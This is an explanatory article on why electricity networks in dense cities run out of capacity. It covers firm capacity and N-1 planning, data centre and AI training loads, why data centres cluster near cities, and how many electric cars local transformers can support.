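# Electricity grid limits on AI data centres and electric-vehicle charging in dense cities

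## What does it mean for a city's grid to be full?

An electricity grid is the network of lines, cables and transformers that carries power from power plants to the buildings that use it. Data centres and electric-vehicle chargers both need connections to it. Data centres are large halls of computers used to train and run artificial intelligence, among other things. In several cities, the companies that run the grid have told new customers to wait, sometimes for years, because the network is full. The Greater London Authority's *West London Electrical Capacity Constraints* (2022) described applicants, including housing developers, who were quoted connection dates as late as 2035. Kuipers's *How to deal with grid congestion* (2025), a Dutch Chamber of Commerce guide that was later updated, counts 14,000 businesses on the Dutch waiting list in December 2025.

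Even grids described as "full" could carry far more electricity over a year than they do. Arup's *Independent review on the FGU Region Grid Model* (2026) covers the area around Utrecht, Gelderland and Flevoland, one of the most crowded parts of the Dutch network. The local network companies told the reviewers that annual consumption had levelled off or fallen in recent years, while demand at the busiest hours kept rising. Arup thought heat pumps and vehicle chargers without smart controls might be a cause. Nationally, the transmission operator TenneT found just over 9,000 MW of unused capacity outside peak hours, equal to 40% of the country's peak demand, according to Dutch News' *Grid operator finds “huge” off-peak store of electricity* (2025).

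Whether a city's grid is full depends on power, the rate at which electricity flows at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total that flows over time, so one megawatt for one hour is one megawatt-hour (MWh). A data centre that draws a steady 50 MW uses 1,200 MWh in a day. A fleet of vehicle chargers that used the same 1,200 MWh in four evening hours would draw 300 MW and need six times as much network capacity.

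Planners build for peak demand, the highest power that customers draw together at any time of year. The ratio of average to peak demand is called the load factor. When it is low, much of the equipment is used well below its capacity outside the busy hours. Grid congestion occurs when expected flows exceed what part of the network can safely carry, which may happen for only a few hours. Con Edison's *January 2026 Reliability Needs Report* (2026), from the utility that serves New York City, projects that the city's main high-voltage area will fall 125 MW short in 2032, against a peak of about 12,050 MW. The shortfall would last three hours on the peak summer day and total roughly 200 MWh.

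### From the power plant to the building

Power plants feed the transmission network, which moves bulk power across regions at high voltage. Raising the voltage reduces the current needed to carry the same power, so the wires heat up less. Near a city, transformers lower the voltage and pass the power to the distribution network, which a different company usually runs. *North Hyde Grid Supply Point* (2024), a plan by the distribution company SSEN for part of west London, describes a typical urban case. Transmission circuits arrive at North Hyde at 275 kilovolts (kV). SSEN carries the power at 66 and 22 kV to smaller substations, which lower the voltage to 11 or 6.6 kV. Cables called feeders, each serving a group of customers, then run under the streets to local transformers, which supply homes and shops at low voltage.

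In 2023/24, the North Hyde substation served about 64,000 customers, with a peak demand of 169 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit used to rate transformers. Hayes, a substation it supplies, served 17,300 of those customers and peaked at 31 MVA. A kerbside charger connects at the bottom of this chain of substations, while a large data centre connects much higher up, sometimes directly to the transmission network.

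### Heat, voltage and the loss of one component

The most common limit is heat. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so doubling the load quadruples the heat, and insulation ages faster when it is hot. The Energy Networks Association's *Engineering Recommendation P2* (2023), the British planning standard for distribution networks, tells planners not to load a circuit so far that it suffers "unacceptable loss of life", meaning the life of the equipment. Since a transformer takes time to warm up, its limit depends on how long the load lasts. In Ireland, ESB Networks' *What is the Demand Capacity Workbook?* allows a transformer rated at 10 MVA to carry 18 MVA for a short period, or up to 15 MVA for several days if the load rises and falls in its usual daily cycle.

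The second limit is voltage. Voltage drops along a cable as current flows, so a customer at the far end of a busy feeder receives a lower voltage than one near the substation. Appliances need the voltage to stay within a legal band, and a long feeder can reach the bottom of that band while the cable is still cool. City feeders are short, so they tend to reach the heat limit first. Arup reports that all the congestion in TenneT's studies of the Utrecht region was thermal, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because TenneT used a simplified calculation that treats voltages as fixed and therefore cannot reveal a voltage problem.

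The third limit comes from a planning rule called the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working if any one of its N components fails. When a cable or transformer fails, its load shifts at once to the equipment still running, so that equipment must already have spare capacity. Under TenneT's version of the rule, the unplanned loss of any single 150 kV circuit, or of any transformer between the 380 kV and 150 kV networks, must not push another component past its limit or interrupt any customer's supply. TenneT runs its network calculation for each of the 8,760 hours in a year.

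The load that a substation or line can carry after its largest single component has failed is its firm capacity. How quickly supply must return after a fault depends on how many megawatts of demand the area has at its peak. The British standard sets these minimums after a first outage:

| Peak demand of the area | Demand that the operator must supply (Energy Networks Association) |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 MW | All of it, once repairs are complete |
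| Over 1 and up to 12 MW | All but 1 MW within three hours, the rest once repairs are complete |
| Over 12 and up to 60 MW | Within 15 minutes, two-thirds of it or all but 12 MW, whichever is less; all of it within three hours |
| Over 60 and up to 300 MW | All but 20 MW at most immediately, all of it within three hours |

A street cable with a load below 1 MW therefore needs no backup, and the spare-component rule applies mainly at substations and above. *Future of Security of Supply* (Turvey, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this table of thresholds to a 1978 edition of the standard and calls for a review. It cites a 2009 survey in which none of the other countries surveyed graded its requirements by size of demand in this way. Most jurisdictions apply N-1 or something similar, while the Australian state of Victoria weighs the probability of a failure against the cost of preventing it.

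New York applies a stricter test. Con Edison plans the city's main high-voltage area to withstand two independent failures in a row, with a short time between them for operators to adjust. The shortfall projected for 2032 would occur only if the area lost a 1,250 MW link from Quebec and then a 987 MW generating unit, which would push several feeders into the area above their normal ratings.

### A worked example

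A substation with three transformers of 60 MVA each can carry 180 MVA, but the planner must assume that one has failed, which leaves 120 MVA of firm capacity. At a typical power factor (the ratio of useful megawatts to megavolt-amperes) of 0.95, the substation can deliver 120 × 0.95 = 114 MW. If existing customers draw 100 MW at the peak, 14 MW remains. Network companies call this headroom, which Northern Powergrid's *Glossary of Terms* defines as the unused capacity below the firm limit.

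The transformers have spare capacity in normal operation. A demand of 100 MW is about 105 MVA, or 58% of the 180 MVA on site. If a data centre asks for another 20 MW, the peak would rise to 120 MW, or 126 MVA, which is still only 70% of the three transformers' combined rating. With one out of service, however, the other two would have to carry 6 MVA more than their combined rating of 120 MVA. The operator therefore turns the request down or makes it wait for a fourth transformer, even though an outage may never happen at the peak hour.

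A real case in Slough, just west of London, follows the same arithmetic. *SSE Network Development in the Slough Area*, a note prepared for a planning inquiry, counts four 90 MVA transformers, subtracts one, and compares the remaining 270 MVA with a peak of 227 MW to find 43 MW of spare capacity. The note treats MVA and MW as equal. At a power factor of 0.95, the spare capacity would be nearer 30 MW, about a third less.

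Operators can also raise firm capacity by using the short-term ratings of their equipment. ESB Networks gives a substation with two 10 MVA transformers a firm capacity of 15 MVA, where the simple rule would give 10. Even a substation loaded above its firm capacity may run normally. If this one carries 18 MVA on a winter evening, each transformer carries 9 MVA, which is within its rating. Only if one fails does the operator have to act, moving 3 MVA to neighbouring substations within 30 minutes. ESB Networks says this negative headroom is "not a problem generally", but treats it as a strong indication that the network needs reinforcement. So a full substation is usually one whose operator will not accept any more risk, and it may still have room for customers who agree to cut their demand after a fault.

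### Bottlenecks further up

The Slough calculation covers only the local transformers. It assumes that the larger substation at Iver, which supplies them, can deliver the extra power. In west London, that assumption is often wrong. The Greater London Authority's table shows that the substation at Feltham peaked at 10.8 MVA in 2021/22, 43% of its 25 MVA rating. But Feltham takes its power from the Laleham supply point, where the entry for the transformers is "zero headroom available", with a date of November 2028. SSEN's *Laleham Grid Supply Point* (2025) gives almost the same peak for Feltham in 2023/24, 10.9 MVA. Hillingdon, at 78% of its rating, had an "upstream cable limitation".

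The bottleneck can also be local. Peak load at the Southfield Road substation was 118% of its rating, while the Ealing supply point above it still had capacity for new connections. The most constrained part of the network between the transmission system and a building limits how much power the customer can draw. Substations below a supply point also share its spare capacity, so adding up the spare capacity of each one overstates how much new demand the area can take. SSEN points out that substations may peak at different times, so the sum of their peaks can overstate the area's existing demand.

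A lack of capacity further up the grid can keep even a single home from being connected. Loyens & Loeff's *Grid congestion and (leasing of) real estate* (2026), a Dutch law firm's review, describes the owners of a new home in Hillegom who asked for a connection in good time and did not get one. The low-voltage grid and the medium-voltage substation had no capacity left, and adding more depended on an expansion of the main grid due in late 2027. In February 2026 a court in The Hague declined to order the grid operator to connect them sooner.

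The Utrecht region, where TenneT has warned of a stop to all new connections, has one interconnected 150 kV network with four links to the 380 kV grid. Power divides among the parallel paths according to their electrical resistance and related properties, regardless of which have room, so one line can reach its limit while another nearby carries half its capacity. Lower demand in one town also shifts flows elsewhere, which Dutch engineers call the waterbed effect. Arup therefore finds that a megawatt of flexible demand frees a megawatt for a new customer only under specific conditions.

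Some networks have no capacity left to promise because customers have reserved more than they use. Loyens & Loeff give the example of a bicycle factory with a contract for 100 kilowatts that never uses more than 80. The operator must still reserve the other 20 when it calculates what it can promise to new customers. Dutch law lets an operator refuse a customer only for physical congestion, where the actual power flows would be too large. Reservations seem to have been a major factor in west London, where the Greater London Authority wrote of "contractually constrained areas" and blamed data centres' requests for absorbing the region's remaining capacity for the rest of the decade. That would help explain why substations with low measured peaks had no capacity for new customers.

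### What is different about dense cities

In a dense city, most of the network lies underground. New York City (2013) reported that underground networks served 86% of its electric load. These networks supply customers by several routes, so they fail less often. But buried cables shed heat more slowly than wires in open air, and cables that share a bank of ducts warm one another, so each must carry less current. *Con Edison's Yorkville Crossing Project* describes the utility's plan for a new duct system from the Bronx into Manhattan, partly to put fewer cables in each set of ducts and so raise the feeders' ratings.

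Space for transformers and substations is also short. Large buildings that need their own transformers often house them in vaults under the pavement, and Con Edison warns builders that these vaults must satisfy the city's transport, buildings, environmental protection and parks departments, as well as the transit authority. Substations need whole plots. The substation at Iver is full and has no room to grow, according to Computer Weekly's *National Grid starts building large scale substation*, so National Grid is building another next door. Inner-city substations seldom have spare land beside them.

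T&D World's *Creative Underground Transmission Construction in Queens* (2023), by a Con Edison executive, shows how few options remain once a district is built up. Old gas- and oil-burning plants in the city faced closure under new pollution limits, and without them the local lines could not reliably meet demand. Con Edison rejected new or larger substations as too costly. There was no room for large solar plants or batteries, and batteries could not have covered shortages of up to 14 hours a day on consecutive days. The utility chose new underground lines. The first ran six miles through Queens. Con Edison budgeted US$275 million for it, including substation upgrades, and expected to save US$40 million of that.

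All this equipment serves unusually dense demand. Con Edison's peak demand in 2024 was 11,910 MW across 604 square miles, or about 7.6 MW per square kilometre. That average includes suburban Westchester County, so Manhattan's figure must be well above it. The Netherlands, also a crowded country, has a peak of roughly 0.7 MW per square kilometre if TenneT's 9,000 MW is 40% of the total. At Con Edison's average, a 100 MW data centre adds as much load at a single site as 13 square kilometres of existing city.

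## How do data centres load the grid, and why do they gather near cities?

A data centre's grid connection has to supply its computers, the plant that cools them and the losses along the way. *Data centres and the power system* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes these demands. The servers, storage and network equipment (the IT load) draw power through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and electronics that take over at once if the grid supply falters. Almost all the electricity this equipment uses ends up as heat, and removing it can take 30% or more of a site's consumption.

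The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the IT equipment. The European average is about 1.5, so a 100 MW connection supports roughly 100 / 1.5 = 67 MW of IT equipment. The best designs have a PUE below 1.1, which would allow more than 90 MW on the same connection. The actual gain is a little smaller, because PUE is normally an annual average and cooling needs more power on the hottest days.

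PUE does not count power lost inside the server rack, because operators measure IT energy before that point. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution wiring and 2–4% in the UPS, then 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the voltage regulators beside the chips. The two steps inside the rack together waste about 12 to 17% of the power that enters it.

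### From city halls to gigawatt campuses

Most data centres are small. ENTSO-E counts more than 10,500 in Europe, with a combined IT power of 12.7 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), an average of 1.2 MW each. A bank or government agency running its own facility typically needs 1 to 5 MW. Colocation sites, whose owners rent out space and power to other firms, and hyperscale sites, which the largest technology companies operate, can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Echo Live's *Data centre in Dublin uses as much power as 200,000 homes* describes an Irish government paper that compared one of these larger sites with a nearby pharmaceutical plant. The plant employed about 2,000 people and needed 10 MW, while the data centre employed fewer people and needed ten times the power.

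AI has raised the upper end of the range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images and permits, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with 1,246 MW of IT power. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings of 103 MW each, or 824 MW in total, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% across the sites that Epoch AI tracks, which would bring Abilene to nearly 1.1 GW. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) gives an expected peak of 1.2 GW.

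Power demand has also grown within each building. Sumnall's *Data centres* gives a figure of about 30 kilowatts for a rack in a colocation site. Mughees and colleagues report that one of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin racks draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. An older city building could therefore run out of electrical capacity while most of its floor is still empty.

### Steady demand and unused reservations

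Data centres run day and night, so their load factor is high. The energy consultancy E3 (2026) puts it at 80–90%, against 30–40% for homes, in a note that carries the name of the data centre developer CloudHQ. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) gives a similar figure from a utility, about 90% for the data centres that Dominion Energy serves in Virginia. E3 points out that where capacity already exists, such customers spread a network's fixed costs over more sales. On a full grid, however, a load this steady will almost certainly add to demand at the busiest hour.

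Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. Such a site can still have a load factor (average draw divided by peak draw) of 90%, because its peak may be well below its capacity. For example, a site with 100 MW of capacity that peaks at 80 MW and averages 70 MW uses 70% of its capacity but has a load factor of 88%.

Data centres often use less power than they have reserved. ENTSO-E gives the example of a site contracted for 50 MW that runs at 20–30 MW for an extended period. Tenants arrive gradually, install less equipment than they have room for, and seldom run it at full power. A colocation site with many small tenants may need two or three years to sell 80–90% of its space. One that leases to a single large company may reach 50–70% quickly and commit the rest within about a year. Ireland's economic research institute, ESRI (2026), models utilisation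 in the country as rising over the ten years after a site first receives power.

AI campuses with one user can fill much faster. Abilene had 103 MW of IT power running in September 2025, 206 MW by December, 412 MW in May 2026 and 618 MW in September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings brought it to 824 MW in November.

As with the Dutch bicycle factory, the network operator cannot treat the unused part of a data centre's contracted capacity as available. Data Center Dynamics' *Ireland's data centers currently only using 25 percent of energy allotted* reported an older comparison in which more than three-quarters of the capacity reserved for Irish data centres was unused. Critics of the grid operator took this as evidence that the shortage was exaggerated. But data centres were still filling their reservations, though slowly, and their electricity use has risen every year since,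 even though new connections around Dublin largely stopped in 2021. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* forecasts that much of the growth to 2034 will come from sites with existing agreements.

Early-stage requests are much weaker evidence of future demand. Utility Dive reported that Dominion had about 48.5 GW of future data centre capacity in various stages of contracting in December 2025, about twelve times the peak demand of all its existing data centres. ENTSO-E notes that developers often apply in several places at once.

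### Power swings within seconds

The power used to train an AI model can be very uneven over seconds, even though it looks like a steady industrial load from hour to hour. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why. Training spreads the work over tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Each one calculates on its own share of the data at close to full power, then stops to exchange results with the others. Because no GPU can start the next step until all have finished, thousands of them drop towards idle power and rise again together. Each cycle can take from less than a second to tens of seconds.

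Mughees and colleagues put the power draw of idle GPUs at 20–25% of full power. A group of GPUs that draws 100 MW could therefore cut its demand by 75 MW or more and return to full power moments later. ENTSO-E reports smaller fluctuations, of 30–60%.

The frequency of power fluctuations matters as well as their size. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators have natural frequencies in that range, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up oscillations, as well-timed pushes do on a swing. Fast changes in load can also make nearby lights flicker.

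Operators can smooth the load inside the data centre. Microsoft's Firefly software gives GPUs extra calculations when their power use drops. This slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method. Operators can also use chip settings that limit how fast power may change, or put batteries in the racks.

Data centres can also drop off the grid suddenly when it has a fault. When the voltage dips, their uninterruptible power supplies protect the computers by switching them to batteries, which removes their load from the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3.8 GW of data centre demand in Northern Virginia disconnected in this way after a routine fault on a 230 kV line. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*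 (Howland, 2026). *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the voltage disturbance reached from Washington to Chicago.

This uses little of a substation's firm capacity, since planners already allow for the site's peak, but it does affect the terms on which grid operators will connect a data centre. PJM is considering a rule requiring large loads to stay connected through brief faults, and several European countries are discussing similar rules.

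### Demand in a few places

The July 2026 disconnection was so large because many data centres stand close together. In a letter to PJM, Blackwell (2026) put the combined peak demand of Dominion's data centres at 4 GW in 2025 and described Virginia's data centre market as bigger than the next five US markets combined. Seven of Dominion's 54 data centre customers accounted for 72% of demand that year.

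Data centres in Ireland used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23% of the country's metered electricity, according to ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23 percent of Ireland's electricity supply in 2025*. That is an average of about 875 MW, most of it in and around Dublin. In 2015 they used 1,240 gigawatt-hours. FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island*, which checked the same official statistics, found that a small number of sites used most of the power.

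The share can be even higher within one city. Data centres account for around 60% of electricity demand in Santa Clara, California, according to *Moving to the source* (Kumar, 2026). A cluster can also use up new network capacity before anyone else benefits. EirGrid, the Irish transmission operator, told the government that a new supply point at Castlebaggot in west Dublin had its capacity "exhausted by data centres before it was completed", RTÉ reported. Officials had intended the supply point to support housing and industry too.

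### Why data centres cluster

Many of these clusters grew up around communications cables. Pure Data Centres Group, a developer, traces the cluster west of London to the "dark fibre" along the M4 motorway, in an account included in Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield's *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*. Dark fibre is optical cable already in the ground and available to lease. Dublin's cluster grew up around a fibre loop called the T50. Cloud companies then built near these cables, and firms that offer AI services now prefer to be near the cloud companies.

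Each company that moves in makes the location more useful to the next. At an internet exchange, dozens or hundreds of networks connect in a few buildings, so a tenant can reach another company through a short cable instead of paying for a long-distance link. Customers and suppliers therefore have reason to rent space there too. Technicians and specialist contractors settle nearby, and Kumar lists skilled labour among the things developers look for, along with land and cooling water. Sumnall adds that developers return to London and Slough, even as spare capacity runs out, because both have strong transmission links and a record of granting planning permission.

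Cloud companies also expand beside their existing sites to limit delays in communication between them. They usually serve a metropolitan area from several data centres, so that one can fail without interrupting customers. A database that must never lose a payment has to record each one at two sites before confirming it, so every confirmation is delayed while a signal travels to the second site and back. This delay, called latency, increases with distance.

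### What distance costs

Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 km per second, about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it covers about 200 km in a millisecond (ms). The table gives the minimum delay for a single exchange and for a task that needs 100 exchanges one after another.

| Length of fibre | One way | Round trip | 100 round trips in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.25 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.05 seconds |
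| 500 km | 2.5 ms | 5 ms | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 10 ms | 1 second |
| 6,000 km | 30 ms | 60 ms | 6 seconds |

Actual delays are longer because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds time. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025), which argues for running AI closer to users, reports average network delays of about 48 ms to several hundred milliseconds for ChatGPT and similar services, depending on the provider and the user's location.

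The difference between 50 km and 1,000 km is large for paired databases because the added delay affects every transaction, but a person waiting for a written answer would not notice a delay of 10 ms.

### Which AI work has to be near its users?

Training can take place almost anywhere, because no user waits for a response while it runs. ENTSO-E, Sumnall and Kumar agree on this, and the huge sites in Abilene and Memphis are far from the main cloud hubs. The GPUs must be near one another, since they exchange results at every step. A company can easily put a whole cluster in a remote place, but dividing it among many small sites with spare power is harder.

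Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is not always urgent either. *Memory Offloading for Large Language Model Inference with Latency SLO Guarantees* (2025) describes jobs that can take hours, such as translating or summarising large collections of text. A delay of several hundred milliseconds makes no difference to this batch work. Laws on where data may be kept are a more likely obstacle to moving it.

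Sources disagree about whether latency draws interactive inference, where a person is waiting for a response, towards cities. ENTSO-E states that it favours city colocation sites and large campuses near metropolitan areas, and Morstyn and colleagues make a similar point. Kumar argues instead that computing takes up most of the response time and the network adds little.

Simple arithmetic supports Kumar's view for text. If a language model takes 50 ms to produce each token (a word or part of a word), a 300-token answer takes 15 seconds. Moving the data centre 1,000 km away adds about 10 ms, or perhaps 30 ms if the user's device must first set up a secure connection. This delay occurs only once, because the tokens then arrive in a continuous stream. Models that reason before they answer generate many hidden tokens before the first visible one (*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language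 Model Inference Hardware*, 2026), so the network accounts for an even smaller share of the wait.

In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent very short requests from seven of Amazon's cloud regions to a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, running in six regions around the world, and timed the arrival of the first token. They collected more than 900,000 samples over three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026. The typical request was fastest when the model ran in the region the request came from. But for the slowest 5% of requests from London, Northern Virginia and Oregon, delays were shortest when the model ran on another continent.

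The likely reason is that requests were queuing for busy GPUs. Martin and Dogar could not see inside Amazon's system, but the network delays they measured stayed steady while response times jumped. They tested only one small model, with prompts of fewer than ten tokens. These requests needed so little computing that the network accounted for an unusually large share of the total delay, so distance should matter less with longer prompts or larger models. For ordinary chat, a data centre several hundred kilometres away with free GPUs can serve a city as well as a crowded one inside it.

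Some interactive uses tolerate less delay. Kumar names calls, cloud gaming and financial trading as cases where milliseconds count, and the same would be true of an AI that takes part in a live conversation. An AI agent that consults a company's database 100 times in sequence would lose a total of one second if the database were 1,000 km away, and six seconds if it were 6,000 km away. Such an agent benefits from being near the data, wherever its user is. This supports the preference for cloud hubs that Pure Data Centres Group describes, and since many hubs are in or near large cities, some inference will run there too.

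Ordinary cloud services vary even more in how far from users they can run. Backups and overnight billing can run far away, and a distant server can deliver most web pages well, although pages that need many successive exchanges will load more slowly. Video services keep copies of popular films near viewers, mainly to avoid sending the same data repeatedly over long distances. ENTSO-E describes real-time systems with delay limits measured in microseconds. Light travels only 200 metres through fibre in one microsecond, so these systems' computers have to be in the same building or very close by. Paired databases can be some tens of kilometres apart, which allows one to be outside the city centre, though often still within the congested grid around it.

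## How much electric-vehicle charging can a city's local network carry?

Charging one electric car at home in Sweden takes about 2,250 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, according to *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (Perotti, Lundblad and colleagues, 2026). That is nearly as much as the average flat in the study uses for everything else (2,350 kWh). Most of this new load falls on street-level feeders and transformers. How many cars they can support depends on the power of the chargers, and even more on how many neighbours charge at once.

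### Types of charging

| Type | Typical power of one charger | Usual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 7–11 kW | Evening and overnight |
| Kerbside | 7–22 kW | Overnight for residents, daytime for visitors |
| Rapid hub | 50–350 kW | Mostly daytime |
| Depot for buses, taxis or lorries | 50–150 kW, sometimes more | Overnight, with top-ups between shifts |

A car charging at home usually stays plugged in for much longer than it needs. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) uses records from 16 Norwegian drivers, who charged at home 194 times a year on average and took about 12.5 kWh each time. A 7.4 kW charger, a common size in Belgium, delivers that in under two hours, but the drivers' cars stayed plugged in for nearly ten hours on average.

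Many people who live in flats cannot charge this way, because they park on the street or in a shared garage without chargers. Perotti and colleagues logged 139 Swedish cars and found that flat-dwellers' cars took about 1,700 kWh a year at home, compared with 2,500 kWh for house owners' cars. Flat-dwellers rely more on public chargers, which typically deliver 11 to 22 kW on Swedish streets and in car parks.

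New York is expanding its kerbside network from 88 charging points to 700, mainly in neighbourhoods with many taxi and ride-hailing drivers and little off-street parking (Gonella, 2026, *Brooklyn firm to add over 600 EV charging points*). The installation contract is worth US$55.3 million, or about US$90,000 for each new point. In neighbouring Yonkers, the first kerbside charger draws power from a nearby building. City leaders say this is easier and cheaper (Hopwood, 2026, *Yonkers plugs into the future with city’s first curbside EV charger*).

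Drivers with nowhere to charge overnight can use a rapid-charging hub. A hub with 20 chargers of 150 kW could draw up to 3 MW, and a depot that charges 100 buses at 100 kW each could draw 10 MW. Sites of this size need their own transformers and usually connect to a higher-voltage feeder or directly to a substation.

### How many cars charge at once

A network company does not have to plan for every charger running at once. It estimates their peak demand using the coincidence factor, which is the highest combined demand of a group of devices divided by the sum of their individual maximums. A thousand 7 kW chargers could in principle draw 7 MW, but at a coincidence factor of 0.2 their highest combined demand is 1.4 MW, or 1.4 kW per charger.

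The factor is low because charging takes little time. A car that needs 7 kWh a day charges for one hour at 7 kW. If a thousand drivers come home at times spread evenly over five hours and plug in on arrival, about 200 cars are charging at any moment. Drivers who plug in every second day charge for twice as long but half as often, so the number of cars charging at any moment stays the same.

Charging records come close to this. The logged Swedish cars peaked at an average of 7.1 kW each, but their combined peak was 1.17 kW per car, a factor of about 0.16. *ev-flow* (2026), a model of charging in eight US regions, gives about 0.25 for 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area if every car starts charging as soon as its driver plugs it in.

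Small groups of cars have higher factors because chance matters more. Suppose each of ten cars on a cable has a one-in-five chance of charging at the busiest moment of the evening. Five or more will then charge together on about 3% of evenings, or roughly once a month, so the planner has to allow for a factor of at least 0.5. Among a thousand cars, the share would rarely exceed 0.24. Averaging therefore lowers the peak load per car much more at a substation than at the last transformer on a street.

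The calculation also assumes that drivers act independently. If a cheap night rate leads many to set timers for the same hour, the factor can rise to 0.6, and the same thousand cars draw 4.2 MW without using more energy overall. *Assessing EV Charging Impacts on Power Distribution Systems* (2025) includes a midnight start as a charging strategy because some owners already set their cars this way.

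Fleet vehicles also charge together because they follow a common timetable. *Analyzing Simultaneous Charging Factors of Electric Vehicles Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (2026) simulated charging in Phu Quoc, Vietnam, and estimated a simultaneous charging factor for buses of 0.76 in 2030, falling to 0.59 in 2040 as the number of electric vehicles grows. At 0.76, the depot with 100 buses would need 7.6 MW, so its connection could be only about a quarter smaller than the chargers' combined rating.

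### Cars compared with a data centre

The number of electric cars equivalent to one data centre depends on whether the comparison is of energy or peak demand. For example, a data centre with a peak demand of 100 MW and a load factor of 0.8 uses 100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or about 701 GWh, a year. A car that takes 7 kWh a day from a 7 kW charger uses 7 kWh × 365 = 2,555 kWh a year, so the same energy would supply about 274,000 cars.

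At a coincidence factor of 0.2, however, about 71,000 cars are enough to reach a combined peak of 100 MW. Each car averages 0.29 kW over the day but adds 1.4 kW to the peak, so the fleet's load factor is about 0.21. For the same energy, the cars need nearly four times as much network capacity as the data centre.

| Coincidence factor | Peak per car | Cars whose combined peak is 100 MW | Peak of 274,000 cars |
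|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (as in the Swedish records) | 1.17 kW | 85,000 | 321 MW |
| 0.2 | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 384 MW |
| 0.6 (many timers set for the same hour) | 4.2 kW | 24,000 | 1,152 MW |

The 71,000 cars would also charge through hundreds of local transformers or more, some of which could reach capacity long before the substation that supplies them. But the cars' peak demand may fall outside the substation's busiest hour, and drivers can often charge at another time.

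### How engineers calculate hosting capacity

Hosting capacity is the amount of new load, such as chargers, that a local network can take without reinforcement. To find it, an engineer starts with a computer model of the feeder and its existing load, adds charging in small steps, and calculates the voltages and power flows after each one. The hosting capacity is the load added before the voltage falls too low at any point or a cable or transformer exceeds its rating.

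If the transformer is the only limit, the sum is simple:

number of cars = (transformer rating − existing load) ÷ (charger power × coincidence factor)

Suppose a 500 kVA transformer carries 400 kVA on its busiest evening. Treating kVA and kW as equal, it has 100 kW to spare. If car chargers together draw 20% of their combined rating at that peak, each 7 kW charger adds an average of 1.4 kW, so the transformer can support 71 more cars with one charger each. A cautious planner would accept fewer, because chance can push the share above 20% in a group of this size.

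The time of charging matters as much as the coincidence factor. If the existing load falls to 150 kVA at 3 a.m., the transformer has 350 kW to spare, enough for 83 cars even if timers raise the factor to 0.6. But if electric heating keeps the night load at 300 kVA, the transformer can supply only 47. A cheaper night rate can therefore relieve the transformer on one street but overload the one on a street with electric heating.

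*Quantifying the power grid hosting capacity gained by coordinating distributed solar* (Nair, Vahid Ghavidel and Annaswamy, 2026) describes three ways to do the full calculation. A static calculation tests a single worst case, which is quick but can mislead. A time-series calculation repeats the test for every hour or quarter-hour over days or seasons. A probabilistic calculation also varies unknowns, such as which households will buy electric cars, and estimates how often the network would exceed a limit.

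How much charging a local network can carry depends heavily on how much of its margin existing customers already use. Iranpour, Hamed and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing Electric Vehicle Charging Impacts*, modelled a university campus in Los Angeles with four times its current charging load. At the worst-affected car park, the voltage fell to about 89% of its nominal value. Charging accounted for at most 1.5 percentage points of that shortfall, and the rest was present in the model even with no cars charging.

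### When chargers follow the same price

Smart chargers can charge cars in the hours when electricity is cheapest. Perotti and colleagues simulated how this would affect local networks across Sweden. Detailed grid data are not public there, so they built synthetic networks for 106,777 populated squares of one square kilometre, which together serve 5.1 million homes. They calibrated these with network companies' data for about a tenth of the squares. They added electric cars, up to the whole private fleet of 4.23 million, and calculated loads and voltages for every quarter-hour of a year, with at least 100 random mixes of households in each square.

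They compared three kinds of charging. In one, drivers charge as the 139 logged owners do now. In another, each house minimises its bill using the hourly wholesale price, known as the spot price. The last adds a power tariff, a monthly fee of €7.40 for each kilowatt of the household's highest demand. With every private car electric, the results were:

| Result (Perotti and colleagues) | Present habits | Spot price only | Spot price and power tariff |
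|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose local transformer is overloaded at least once a year | 0.5% | 42% | 6.9% |
| Customers on a network where the voltage falls too low at the far end | 4.5% | 31% | 3.4% |
| Rise in the typical transformer's peak | 44% | 166% | 70% |
| Extra transformer capacity needed | 0.6% | 72% | 7% |

The spot price shifts charging out of the evening peak but creates a higher peak at about 3 a.m., when electricity is cheapest. The price reflects supply and demand across a large region, not the load on a particular street. The power tariff makes each household charge more slowly, but neighbours still charge during the same hours.

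The tariff therefore works best where few homes share a transformer. When a transformer serves one to five customers, a single household's peak is close to the transformer's peak, and the tariff usually kept the transformer's peak lower than present charging habits did. On transformers serving 21 to 150 customers, the tariff led to about 15 times as much overloading as present habits. Perotti and colleagues suggest charging for the combined peak of a group of households rather than for each household's peak.

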